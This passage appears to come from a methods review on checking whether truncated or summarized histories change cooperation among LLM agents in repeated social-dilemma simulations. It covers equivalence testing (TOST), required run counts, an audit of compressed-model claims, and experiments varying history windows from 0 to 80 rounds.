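A full run is one of many histories the same settings could have produced, so a shortcut shouldn't have to reproduce it round by round. *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation* (2026) similarly argues that a single recorded answer is one random draw, so whether a model matches it shows little about how faithful the model is.

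Scoring by exact matches can even favour the wrong agent. Suppose the full agent cooperates with probability 0.7 in a certain situation. A perfect copy has the same probability, and the two make the same move with probability

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

Suppose the full agent chooses at random in a given situation and cooperates 70 percent of the time. A rule that always cooperates would match its decisions 70 percent of the time, but a perfect copy making its own random choices would match only 58 percent of the time. A researcher who compares the decisions one by one would therefore choose the rule over the perfect copy, although the rule never defects. The researcher can avoid this mistake by asking the full agent and the shortcut for many decisions in the same situation and comparing how often each cooperates.

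Differences in wording may not matter. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* that, in conversations of up to 1,000 rounds, agents kept using new words while separate runs stayed fairly close in meaning. A cooperation study should compare what agents do and, if their messages matter, what they promise or threaten, rather than whether the transcripts match.

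### Comparing single decisions and whole runs

In a one-step comparison, the researcher gives the full agent and the shortcut agent the same history and compares their next decisions. The shortcut agent sees that history only through its window or summary. In a free-running comparison, the researcher lets the full and shortcut runs each continue from their own agents' decisions, then compares the outcomes.

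*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) used one-step comparisons to check simulated customers against real ones. At points 30, 60 and 90 percent of the way through a real customer's messages, the simulator received the conversation so far and wrote the next message. The simulator's message and the customer's actual next message followed the same history, so earlier differences could not affect the result. To test a shortcut, a researcher would compare it with the full agent instead of a real customer.

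Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, used both kinds of comparison with Rock-Paper-Scissors. The models saw a game between players with hidden strategies and had to continue it as those players would. Some players followed a rule that depended on the opponent's last move. When the models received the correct history before every move, DeepSeek Reasoner chose the right move 93.3 percent of the time, GPT-5 82.5 percent, GPT-5-mini 54.2 percent and DeepSeek Chat 52.5 percent. The last two therefore often failed to apply the rule even for a single move. The better models also made errors when they continued the game from their own moves, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to difficulty following the rule over a long game.

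A small difference in a one-step comparison can lead to a large difference over many rounds. Suppose two full agents have always cooperated so far, each continues to do so with probability 0.99 per round, and neither ever cooperates again after a defection. Cooperation then lasts 20 rounds in 67 percent of games. If a shortcut lowers the probability to 0.97, a difference of only 2 percentage points, cooperation lasts 20 rounds in just 30 percent of games.

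If the histories all come from full runs in which agents nearly always cooperate, the test shows little about how the shortcut agent responds to a defection. The researcher can add histories from shortcut runs and others in which a player defects at a chosen point.

A free-running comparison includes these consequences but can miss a wrong decision rule. The models in the Rock-Paper-Scissors study identified the wrong strategy in 282 cases. In 41.8 percent of these, the overall frequencies of the three moves were still within 2 percentage points of the correct ones. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found a similar mismatch between group and individual behaviour. If a shortcut passes the free-running comparison but fails the one-step comparison, its errors either cancel out or do not matter under the current rules.

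Testing each agent against fixed opponents takes less compute and gives more control, but a change that has a small effect in these tests may have a large effect in a group. Ye and colleagues tested agents against four simple strategies, including tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Against these opponents, the change from plain sentences to a bulleted list altered GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27.1 points, compared with 75.2 points when two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other. Interaction also increased the effect for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash but reduced it for DeepSeek-V3.2.

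### Extra arms

An arm is a set of runs under one condition. The basic experiment has two arms, full and shortcut. A few more arms can show what causes a difference between them and whether the experiment could detect one.

In the 50-round example, the researcher could test several strengths of compression, using windows of 50, 20, 10 and 5 rounds. The 50-round window removes nothing, so a difference there beyond chance points to an error in the software. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai made a similar check before each disturbance by running their software with the disturbance set to zero, and all 1,280 of these trials in their main experiment reproduced the original text. If shorter windows produce larger differences, lost history is a plausible cause. The differences need not grow gradually. For example, agents that respond only to the last move would behave the same with all four windows but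 differently with no history.

**Controlling for prompt length.** A window removes information and also shortens the prompt, and either could change cooperation. In the study by Wang and colleagues, longer records did not help the models identify players' strategies and often made them worse at it, although a conventional statistical method identified every player. To separate the two causes, researchers can replace the missing rounds with irrelevant text of the same length. If cooperation returns to the level of the full runs, the shorter prompt was probably responsible, and if it stays at the level of the shortcut runs, the missing information probably was. The filler could itself distract the agents, so more than one kind is worth trying.

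A summary needs a different control because it presents the past in a new form. The researcher can add the summary to the complete history, so that no information is missing. Ye and colleagues compared complete histories written as tables or sentences, with and without summary statistics. Across the four versions, cooperation differed by at most 6.2 points for GPT-5.2 and 13.8 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the Gemini difference was not statistically significant.

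One arm places a single shortcut agent among full agents to show how a group responds to one altered member. Huynh and colleagues ran a comparable test by mixing models. In 60 games, groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target of 120 units. When Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, only 11 of 30 groups did. A shortcut agent that skips only its last contribution gives 18 units instead of 20. If the other five agents give 20 each, this lowers the group's average by less than 2 percent but leaves the pool at 118, short of the target. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 usually contributed slightly more than necessary and could absorb the loss. The researcher should rotate the shortcut agent through all positions in case player order matters. Groups of only shortcut agents still need their own test, since full agents may compensate for one unusual member.

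The researcher deliberately damages the shortcut and checks that the test rejects it. For example, the window could show rounds from a different game, so that the prompt looks normal but its contents are wrong. If the damaged version passes, either the agents don't use their history in this game or the experiment has too few runs to detect the damage. In both cases, a pass for the real shortcut is weak evidence that it works.

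A severely damaged shortcut is easy to detect, so the researcher also needs a version with an error only slightly larger than the equivalence margin. Suppose agents cooperate in 80 percent of decisions and the margin is 5 points. Turning one in ten cooperative moves into a defection lowers the rate by 8 points, before the other players react. If the budget allows only one extra arm, this is probably the one to choose, because a claim of agreement within 5 points needs a test that can reject an 8-point error.

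## How can statistics show that two sets of runs agree?

Suppose five full runs of a game average 62 percent cooperation, five shortcut runs average 65 percent, and the rates in both sets have a standard deviation of 15 points. A t-test, which checks whether a difference is larger than chance would usually produce, finds no significant difference. This doesn't show that the shortcut works, because with so few runs the data are compatible with anything from a 15-point fall in cooperation to a 21-point rise.

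A significance test assumes no difference and looks for evidence against that assumption. Finding none may mean that the two sets agree, or only that the researcher made too few runs to detect a difference. People often assume the first without ruling out the second. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles that one psychology journal had published up to August 2016. In almost all of them, that conclusion rested on a non-significant result.

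Checking the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size, doesn't solve the problem. Drug researchers used to do this to show that two versions of a drug reached the bloodstream in equal amounts. They declared the versions equivalent if a significance test found no difference and had an estimated power of at least 80 percent to detect one that mattered. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, showed that more precise data could make a study fail. In one example, differences of up to 20 units were acceptable. A study that measured a difference of 10 units with a standard error of 6 passed, but one that measured the same difference with a standard error of 2 failed because the difference was then significant. The method could also accept drugs that differed by the full 20 units, and the maximum risk of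 this error rose towards 20 percent as studies grew.

### Two one-sided tests

Schuirmann found that another method, the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST), worked better. It starts from the opposite assumption, that the two versions differ by at least the equivalence margin, and requires the data to rule this out. For a shortcut, let Δ be the true difference in average cooperation between shortcut runs and full runs, and let m be the margin. The hypotheses are

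H₀: Δ ≤ −m or Δ ≥ m

H₁: −m < Δ < m.

The researcher measures a difference D and calculates its standard error SE, which is the typical size of the chance error in D. Two ordinary t-tests then compare D with the two ends of the margin:

t_L = (D + m)/SE and t_U = (D − m)/SE.

A large enough t_L rules out a fall of m points or more, and a t_U far enough below zero rules out a rise of m points or more. The researcher may claim equivalence only if both tests succeed. When each test uses a 5 percent error rate (α = 0.05), the risk of accepting a shortcut that changes cooperation by m points or more is at most 5 percent.

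The researcher can carry out the same procedure more simply by calculating a 90 percent confidence interval for Δ and checking that all of it lies between −m and m. The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 percent because each of the two tests leaves 5 percent in its own tail.

With 40 runs in each arm instead of five, the example from the beginning has a standard error of 3.35 points. For a margin of 10 points, t_L is 3.88 and t_U is −2.09. Both are beyond the critical values of ±1.66, so the shortcut passes the test. For a margin of 5 points, t_U is −0.60, so the shortcut fails. The table shows how the results for the same 3-point difference change as the number of runs grows.

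| Runs per arm | 90% interval for the difference | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within 10 points? | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −14.6 to 20.6 | No | No | No |
| 40 | −2.6 to 8.6 | No | Yes | No |
| 400 | 1.3 to 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With 400 runs, the difference is both statistically significant and small enough to ignore. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a chapter of Lakens's online textbook, gives a similar example about mood ratings. The groups differed by 0.32 scale points, and with 15 people in each, the result was inconclusive. With 200 per group and the same averages, the difference was statistically significant, but the groups were equivalent to within half a point.

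Failing TOST doesn't show that a shortcut changes cooperation. The data may be too noisy to tell, and more runs could give an answer. When the standard error is large enough, even a measured difference of zero fails. Schuirmann considered this a strength, and criticized a rival test because it could declare two drugs equivalent however imprecise the study was. But researchers have to fix the number of runs in advance, because if they keep adding runs and repeating the test until it passes, they will accept bad shortcuts more than 5 percent of the time.

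### Choosing the margin

Schuirmann left the choice of margin to experts in the subject rather than to statisticians. In a cooperation study, the margin should depend on the size of the effect that the long simulation is meant to detect. Suppose the researcher wants to know whether punishment raises cooperation by 20 points. With a margin of m points, the shortcut could raise cooperation by up to m points in the runs without punishment and lower it by up to m points in the runs with punishment, so the measured effect could be wrong by up to 2m points. If the margin is 10 points in each condition, a true effect of 20 points could appear as anywhere from 0 to 40. If the margin is 5 points, it would appear as between 10 and 30, which preserves its direction.

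The researcher can also apply TOST directly to the error in the effect, using full and shortcut runs with and without punishment. A margin of 5 points on that error would keep a 20-point effect between 15 and 25. Other outcomes need margins in their own units. In GovSim's fishery, a margin of 2 tons for each agent's catch would be too wide, because an increase of that size can empty the lake.

Lakens suggests that psychologists who have no theoretical or practical reason to choose a particular margin can use the smallest effect that their sample is large enough to test. With 100 people per group, this is about 0.41 standard deviations. The rule suits shortcuts badly, because a researcher who made fewer runs would get a wider margin. The purpose of a shortcut also usually gives a practical reason to choose a particular margin.

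A small change in the margin can change whether two sets of results count as equivalent. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), 47 people rated how closely the answers of ten language models matched reference answers. Eight of the models had similar scores, which gives 28 pairs to compare. All 28 pairs were equivalent within a margin of 5 percentage points, but only 24 were within 3. A researcher who set the margin after seeing these results could pick whichever one gave the conclusion they wanted.

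*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (Kim, Zouhar and colleagues, 2026) compares coherent translations with documents assembled from the work of several translation systems. The researchers set a margin for each outcome in advance: 3 points for quality scores on a 100-point scale, and 0.5 for the number of errors per passage, about a fifth of the usual number. The coherent documents scored 86.11 on average and the mixed ones 86.93, and these scores were equivalent under TOST. Yet when raters saw matching passages side by side, they identified the coherent one as the work of a single translator in 87.3 percent of trials, so the scoring method had missed a visible difference. Two sets of runs with equivalent cooperation rates can likewise differ in ways that the cooperation rate doesn't capture.

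### How many runs the test needs

Suppose the shortcut changes nothing, so the true difference is zero. There are n runs in each arm, and cooperation rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ. The standard error of the difference is then

SE = σ√(2/n).

If σ is known, TOST accepts the shortcut when D lies between −(m − z₁₋α·SE) and m − z₁₋α·SE, where z₁₋α is a cut-off from the normal distribution. The probability of this is

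2Φ(m/SE − z₁₋α) − 1,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Setting this equal to the desired power, 1 − β, gives

m/SE = z₁₋α + z₁₋β/₂.

The error probability β appears as β/2 because a perfect shortcut can fail in two ways, by chance landing too high or too low. Substituting the standard error and solving for n gives the number of runs per arm:

n = 2σ²(z₁₋α + z₁₋β/₂)²/m².

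For α = 0.05 and 80 percent power, the two cut-offs are 1.645 and 1.282, so n is about 17.1σ²/m². Lakens gives the same formula with the margin measured in standard deviations. The table shows how many runs each arm needs.

| Standard deviation between runs | Margin of 3 points | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 48 | 18 | 5 |
| 8 points | 122 | 44 | 11 |
| 15 points | 429 | 155 | 39 |
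| 30 points | 1,713 | 617 | 155 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs needed. The formula also gives the margin that a given number of runs can support. Curvo and colleagues were limited to three runs per arm when they reproduced GovSim's results. With that many runs and a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin is about 36 points. This is too small, because the researcher has to estimate the standard deviation from the same few runs. Using the t distribution to allow for this raises the margin to about 44 points. With a margin of 10 points and three runs per arm, even a perfect shortcut would pass less than 1 percent of the time.

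These numbers also assume that the shortcut has no effect. If it raised cooperation by 2 points, it would still be acceptable under a 5-point margin, but the true difference would be only 3 points from the limit. The test would then need about 310 runs per arm instead of 155. Testing for an error in the effect of punishment also takes more runs, because four sets of runs contribute chance variation instead of two. For a 5-point margin, each set needs about 309 runs, or 1,236 in all.

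The standard deviation has to come from earlier full runs, and a small pilot estimates it poorly. If 20 pilot runs give a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true value is about 11 to 22 points. The number of runs needed for a 5-point margin then ranges from about 90 to 330, so planning for more runs than the best estimate is sensible.

A researcher can reduce the number of full runs by making more shortcut runs, which take less computing. With four shortcut runs for every full run, 97 full runs and 388 shortcut runs give the same precision as 155 of each. Even with unlimited shortcut runs, that precision requires at least 78 full runs, because the full runs contribute their own chance variation. When the two sets differ in size, Lakens recommends Welch's t-test, which doesn't assume that both sets vary equally.

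Continuing a full run and a shortcut run from the same saved opening, then analysing the difference within each pair, can help more. If r is the correlation between the two cooperation rates in a pair, the number of pairs needed is the formula's number of runs per arm multiplied by 1 − r. With a correlation of 0.6, 62 openings, each continued both ways, replace 155 separate runs per arm. The two full-history continuations from each opening give an early indication of r. If continuations from the same opening soon diverge widely, r is close to zero and pairing saves few runs.

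A short test can be practical even when a long full run isn't. In the earlier example with five agents and 400 tokens a round, 155 full runs of 50 rounds require about 395 million input tokens, which is less than two full runs of 500 rounds. If the test used 500 rounds instead, the 155 full runs alone would need about 39 billion.

If the claim is that several outcomes agree, such as the cooperation rate, total earnings and the average catch, the shortcut has to pass a separate TOST for each. The researcher doesn't need a stricter error rate, because the claim already requires every test to pass. But that requirement makes passing harder, so with 80 percent power on each of three independent outcomes, a perfect shortcut passes all three only 51 percent of the time.

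### Why rounds don't count as separate observations

Agents in one run influence each other, and early moves can affect all later ones. The sample size is therefore the number of independent runs, however many decisions each contains. Suppose ten two-player runs of 50 rounds have an average cooperation rate of 50 percent. If the 1,000 decisions were independent, the standard error of the average would be 1.6 points. But if cooperation rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 15 points, the true standard error is 4.7 points, and the 1,000 decisions estimate the average about as precisely as 111 independent ones would.

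Treating decisions as independent makes a bad shortcut more likely to pass. A researcher who did this would conclude that a 5-point margin needs only 1,713 decisions per arm, which 18 runs would supply. With 18 runs, a shortcut that changed cooperation by exactly 5 points would pass this flawed test about 22 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. Even a perfect shortcut would almost never pass a correct test with so few runs.

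A longer run measures more precisely how much those particular agents cooperated, but it provides no further evidence about how other runs would have gone. If agents settle into cooperation or defection in the first few rounds, another 450 rounds add little new information.

Sometimes individual tasks are the right unit for measuring uncertainty. In *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Iyer, Khetharpal and colleagues (2026) tested whether a cheaper model with extra software could match a stronger model at turning 635 written rules into computer workflows. They ran each version once, at temperature zero, and estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the rules. They found the two versions equivalent to within 5 points on one measure of quality. The model's answer to one rule had no effect on the next, so each rule counted as a separate observation.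 Resampling the rounds of a single cooperation run would not show how much a second run might differ.

### When runs split between cooperation and defection

TOST as described so far compares only averages, so with enough runs it would accept a shortcut that turned moderate cooperation into a mix of complete success and complete failure with the same average.

The researcher should plot the cooperation rate of every run before testing anything. A two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can then compare the whole distributions. It finds the largest gap, across all cooperation rates x, between the share of full runs at or below x and the share of shortcut runs at or below x. Suppose ten full runs all have cooperation rates between 60 and 80 percent, while seven shortcut runs are close to 100 percent and three are close to zero. All of the full runs but only 30 percent of the shortcut runs are at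 or below 80 percent, so the largest gap is 70 points. With ten runs in each set, chance alone produces a gap at least this large only 1.2 percent of the time.

This test can reveal a difference, but a non-significant result is no more evidence of agreement than it was for averages. To claim agreement, the researcher needs a limit for the gap, fixed in advance. Let G be the largest gap in the data and g the largest acceptable gap, both written as fractions. If each arm has n runs, the distributions agree within g at the 5 percent level when

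G + 2√(ln(4/α)/(2n)) < g, with α = 0.05.

The added term comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far a sample's distribution is likely to be from the true one. The inequality works for distributions of any shape, including split ones, but it is strict. With 155 runs per arm, the added term alone is 0.24. Showing with 80 percent power that two identical distributions agree within 0.20 takes about 500 runs per arm.

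It is cheaper to compare only the split. Before the comparison, the researcher defines a cooperative run, for example as one with a cooperation rate above 90 percent, and a failed run as one below 10 percent. TOST then compares the share of runs in each category. If p is the share in both arms, the variance between runs is p(1 − p), so the formula becomes

n = 2p(1 − p)(z₁₋α + z₁₋β/₂)²/m².

If half the runs are cooperative, showing that the two arms agree to within 20 percentage points requires 108 runs per arm, and 10 points requires 429. The same calculation applies when groups either reach a target or miss it, as in the experiments of Huynh and colleagues. Comparing these rates won't detect differences within a category, so runs that are neither cooperative nor failed still need checking. It also works poorly for rare outcomes, since a collapse that occurs in one run in 200 may not appear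 in either arm.

### An audit of claims about compressed models

Compressing a language model means storing its numbers less precisely so that it needs less memory and computation. Developers often report that a compressed model's quality is almost unchanged, which is the kind of claim a researcher wants to make about a shortcut. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined both the data and the claims.

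Singh collected 1,707 paired comparisons in which a compressed model and its original had answered the same test questions. The median difference in accuracy was 2.2 percentage points, but the median share of questions that only one model got right was 12 percent, about five times as large. The difference in accuracy was smaller because improvements and new mistakes largely cancelled out. In 145 comparisons, the two models had the same accuracy, yet in 128 of these they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, on 198 geography questions, the compressed model got 34 wrong that the original had answered correctly and 34 right that the original had missed.

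With a margin of 2 points, about 70 percent or more of these comparisons were inconclusive, showing neither equivalence nor a significant difference. Between 5 and 17 percent showed equivalence, depending on the age of the models, and between 6 and 27 percent showed a significant difference.

Singh also audited 17 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, 16 of which met the audit's rules. None of the 16 came with a margin declared in advance or with item-level answers for the tasks it was about. Five came with too little information for a numerical assessment. Of the other 11, ten were based on enough questions for a 2-point margin, by Singh's calculation. The audit shows that readers had no stated standard for judging the claims and couldn't repeat the analysis, but it doesn't show that the claims were wrong or that most of the tests were too small.

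The calculation of the required number of questions contains an error, however. For paired answers, the formula is

n = d(z₁₋α + z₁₋β/₂)²/m²,

where d is the share of questions on which one model is right and the other wrong. Singh's printed equation 2 uses z₁₋β, which is 0.8416 for 80 percent power, where this formula uses 1.2816. The smaller number would be correct if a perfect compressed model could fail only by doing too badly or only by doing too well. Singh assumes a true difference of zero, so it can fail either way, and the actual power is about 60 percent. Appendix E.1 explains why the 1.645 is one-sided but gives no reason for the 0.8416.

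For 80 percent power, all of Singh's required sizes should be about 39 percent larger. The typical requirement for a 2-point margin rises from 1,855 questions to 2,570. The ten adequate tests remain adequate. The other test, from the paper that introduced the compression method GPTQ, used 1,838 questions. Singh judged it borderline because its requirement ranged from 1,364 to 4,328 questions, depending on how many answers the compression had changed. After the correction, even the lowest requirement is about 1,890, so the test is too small across the whole range. The correction doesn't affect the counts of item-level changes or the findings about margins and released data.

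### From test questions to interacting agents

Singh's comparisons rely on both models receiving the same questions. In free-running comparisons, the agents soon create different histories, so they may face entirely different situations in round 30 of a full run and round 30 of a shortcut run. Matching decisions by round would then measure both how the agents decide and how far the runs have diverged. The paired formula suits one-step comparisons better, because there both agents receive the same history before each decision.

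Even when given the same history, two copies of an agent that chooses partly at random will often disagree, so the researcher has to compare the full agent with itself before interpreting its disagreement with the shortcut agent. Pairing the two agents' decisions by history helps most when the history largely determines the choice. Suppose both agents cooperate 95 percent of the time after half the histories and 5 percent of the time after the rest. They disagree on only 9.5 percent of decisions, and showing that their cooperation rates agree within 5 percentage points takes 326 histories. Without pairing, it would take 1,713 decisions from each agent. The histories should come from separate runs, since several histories from one run aren't independent.

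Passing such a test doesn't show that whole runs agree. A wrong answer to one test question doesn't change the next question, but one defection can change every later round, so a small difference in single decisions can grow over a run. The results of whole runs therefore need their own margin, and Singh's question counts can't be used as the number of runs needed.

One of Singh's experiments is closer to the problem of repeated runs. It compared two compression methods, GPTQ and AWQ, which use a small sample of text to adjust the compressed model. Singh repeated the process with five random samples for each of eight combinations of model and test. In five of the eight, which method did better depended on the sample. On one test with 14,042 questions, the variation between samples was still 1.6 to 5.9 times the standard error calculated from the questions. Adding questions could not have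 removed this uncertainty, because each sample affected all the answers together, as the early moves of a run can affect all its later rounds.

Singh proposes a five-line standard for reporting claims of equivalence. The table adapts each line to shortcuts in cooperation simulations.

| Singh's standard | For a shortcut in a cooperation study |
|---|---|
| Declare a margin | Fix a margin for each outcome before the comparison and explain it by the effect under study |
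| Run the paired equivalence test at that margin | Apply TOST to the results of whole runs, using pairs only where runs share a saved opening |
| Report item-level changes beside the net difference | Show the result of every run and, for one-step comparisons, how often decisions changed in each direction |
| Compare the sample size with the size required | Give the number of independent runs, their standard deviation and the number that the margin requires |
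| Release the item-level outputs | Release the decisions from every run, with the model version and settings |

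## Does cutting or summarizing history change how much agents cooperate?

Cutting or summarizing history changes cooperation in many games, and by much more than a margin of 5 or 10 points. The best evidence is on cutting. Liu and colleagues varied the window of past rounds that agents could see, from 0 to 80, and kept the rest of the game the same. Cooperation fell as the window grew from 2 rounds to 80 in 18 of their 28 combinations of model and game. There is less evidence on summaries, and it comes from tasks other than social dilemmas.

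### Windows from 0 to 80 rounds

The experiment ran every combination of seven open-weight models, four games and nine window lengths three times, for a total of 756 runs. All the agents in a game normally used the same model and the same window. In each round, they saw the moves and payoffs from the rounds inside the window, wrote down their reasoning and chose a move. Later prompts left out this reasoning, so they contained nothing from rounds outside the window.

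The games probably ran to their limit of 500 rounds, since the reported total of 378,000 pieces of reasoning matches 756 runs of that length. According to the paper, each game continued with a probability of 0.99 after every round, but this would have ended the average game after about 100 rounds, so that probability was probably only stated in the agents' prompt.

The first two games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public goods game. In the third, the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. If the claims match, both players receive that amount. Otherwise, the player with the lower claim receives that claim plus 2 points, and the other player receives the lower claim minus 2. For example, claiming 4 against a claim of 5 earns 6 points. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation. The fourth game, the Trust Game, resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma but has different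 payoffs for its two roles. The table shows cooperation rates in percent for seven of the 28 combinations.

| Game and model | 0 rounds | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-120B | 42.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Public goods, GPT-OSS-120B | 0.0 | 72.5 | 75.4 | 50.4 | 13.1 | 4.0 |
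| Public goods, Llama-3.3-70B | 2.9 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Traveler's Dilemma, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 25.9 | 98.3 | 88.9 | 50.2 | 61.9 | 8.0 |
| Trust Game, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.2 | 100 | 50.8 | 47.0 | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Trust Game, Mistral-7B | 14.5 | 21.8 | 37.8 | 40.2 | 37.6 | 34.8 |

In the 18 combinations where cooperation declined, it was 3 to 85 points lower with a window of 80 rounds than with one of 2, and in half of them the drop exceeded 39 points. The window could affect a model's cooperation in one game but not in another. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with any window of at least one round, but almost stopped contributing to the public good with a window of 80 rounds.

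The window length at which cooperation falls also varies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate fell 49 percentage points between windows of 3 and 5 rounds. A researcher who tested it only with windows of 20 and 80 rounds would conclude that history length hardly matters. In the Trust Game, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in 98.7 percent of decisions with a window of 5 rounds, 57.6 percent with 10 and 14.8 percent with 20.

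Several of Liu and colleagues' results contradict their description of the other ten combinations as cooperating at least 95 percent of the time at every window length. With no history, nine of the ten cooperated less than 55 percent of the time. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B dropped to 90.2 percent in the Trust Game with a 10-round window. In the Traveler's Dilemma, Llama-4-Scout cooperated in only 0.4 percent of decisions with one round of history but in 99.2 percent with two. The one-round agents earned an average of 4 points a round, so they had apparently settled on claiming 4 each, which was scored as almost complete defection.

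In five of the ten combinations, all Prisoner's Dilemmas, agents with any history almost always cooperated, so these combinations are a weak test of how a window affects cooperation after someone defects.

### Few runs and no full run

Three runs per combination are enough to reveal a 70-point fall in cooperation, but not to establish agreement within 5 points. In the Traveler's Dilemma with a 40-round window, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in 34.2 percent of decisions on average, with a standard deviation of 46.6 points, which is consistent with one run near full cooperation and two near zero. Even a small standard deviation can be misleading with so few runs. For GPT-OSS-20B in the public goods game with an 80-round window, the paper reports an average cooperation rate of 5.2 percent with a standard deviation of 0.4 points in one place, and 21.2 percent with a standard deviation of 22.3 points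 in another.

None of the runs kept the complete history to the end. By round 500, an agent with the longest window saw 80 of the 499 earlier rounds, or 16 percent. The experiment therefore compares shortcuts with each other, not with a full run. Complete histories might not lower cooperation further, because longer windows don't always lower it. In the Traveler's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation went from 78.4 percent with a 5-round window to 100 percent with 10 rounds and 66.6 percent with 20. The 80-round window is the closest available substitute for a full run, but it's unknown how closely their results would match.

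### What the record contains

Liu and colleagues tested five models in the Trust Game to separate the effect of the history's contents from that of prompt length. They kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced the older ones with invented rounds in which both players cooperated. The table gives the cooperation rates in percent, with the ordinary 2-round and 80-round windows for comparison.

| Model | Last 2 rounds only | Last 80 rounds | 78 invented rounds, then the last 2 | 60 invented rounds, then the last 20 |
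|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2 | 9.5 | 84.0 | 24.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7 | 3.4 | 36.3 | 18.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8 | 6.9 | 97.4 | 53.8 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 45.0 | 2.2 | 87.9 | 45.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 | 34.8 | 45.4 | 29.8 |

All five models cooperated more with 78 invented rounds than with 80 real ones, although the prompts were equally long. Prompt length therefore cannot explain the low cooperation with 80 real rounds. The experiment had no arm with neutral filler text, so length may still have some effect of its own. With 40 real rounds, cooperation had returned to 10.6 percent for Gemma-3-12B and 11.6 percent for Llama-4-Scout.

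A second version of the test, in the Traveler's Dilemma, is closer to what a crude summary might do. The invented rounds followed the agents' actual mix of claims, except that claims of 3 became 2 and claims of 4 became 5. This preserved roughly how often players had claimed high or low, but lost the exact amounts. The change had little effect on GPT-OSS-20B, which cooperated in 3.1 percent of decisions with 78 such rounds and two real ones, compared with 2.7 percent with its real history. Under the same conditions, Gemma-3-12B's cooperation rose from 35.3 percent to 94.5 percent.

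The researchers also looked at the words the agents used. As the window grew from 2 to 80 rounds, GPT-OSS-20B used words such as "trust" and "mutual" less than half as often, and words about risk and betrayal slightly less often. They conclude that long records make agents think less about future cooperation rather than making them more suspicious. But agents have less cooperation to write about when everyone defects, so the defection could have caused the change in vocabulary, rather than the reverse.

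Training gives somewhat stronger evidence. The researchers trained Mistral-7B on 1,751 pieces of future-focused reasoning from the public goods game. With an 80-round window, its cooperation then rose from 50.3 to 99.9 percent in that game and from 16.6 to 95.9 percent in the Traveler's Dilemma, which was not in the training data. They chose the texts for their reasoning, regardless of the final move, but 98 percent of texts in this style ended in a contribution, so the training may simply have taught the model to cooperate. Either way, a window that changes the behaviour of one version of a model may have no effect on a retrained version.

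### Leaving out written reasoning

Researchers can also save tokens by asking agents for a move without reasoning. Liu and colleagues repeated all the games this way and concluded that reasoning makes the decline worse. With an 80-round window, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 100 percent of Trust Game decisions without reasoning and in 6.9 percent with it. To illustrate the effect, they picked the game in which reasoning lowered each model's cooperation the most. Across all 28 combinations at 80 rounds, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17, lower in four and the same in seven. In one large exception, Gemma-3-12B contributed to the public good 53.0 percent of the time with reasoning and never without it.

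The runs without reasoning also contain a pattern that looks like an error. Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated in the Trust Game with every window from 1 to 80 rounds except the 3-round one, where it cooperated 60.9 percent of the time. Gemma-3-12B never contributed to the public good except with the 3-round window, where it contributed 79.2 percent of the time. Both results are close to those from the runs with reasoning at the same window, which were 50.8 and 71.0 percent. A plausible explanation is that the games with the 3-round window used the wrong prompt. If the researchers had compared only windows of 3 and 80 rounds, they could have mistaken this for an effect of memory.

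A researcher who tests a history window with short answers and then asks for reasoning in the main study has tested a different agent from the one in the study. The effects of shortening the history and shortening the answers can interact, so the comparison with full runs has to include both.

### Groups with mixed windows

Some simulations might give a few important agents a complete history and the rest a short window. Liu and colleagues paired an agent that saw 2 rounds with one that saw 80 in the Trust Game. In all five models tested, the agent with the short window cooperated more, by 10 to 28 percentage points. Two Llama-4-Scout agents with 2-round windows cooperated 45.2 percent of the time. When one of them had an 80-round window instead, it cooperated 4.2 percent of the time and its short-window partner 32.3 percent. The short-window agent was always Player 1, and the game's payoffs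 depend on the role, so the role may explain some of the gap.

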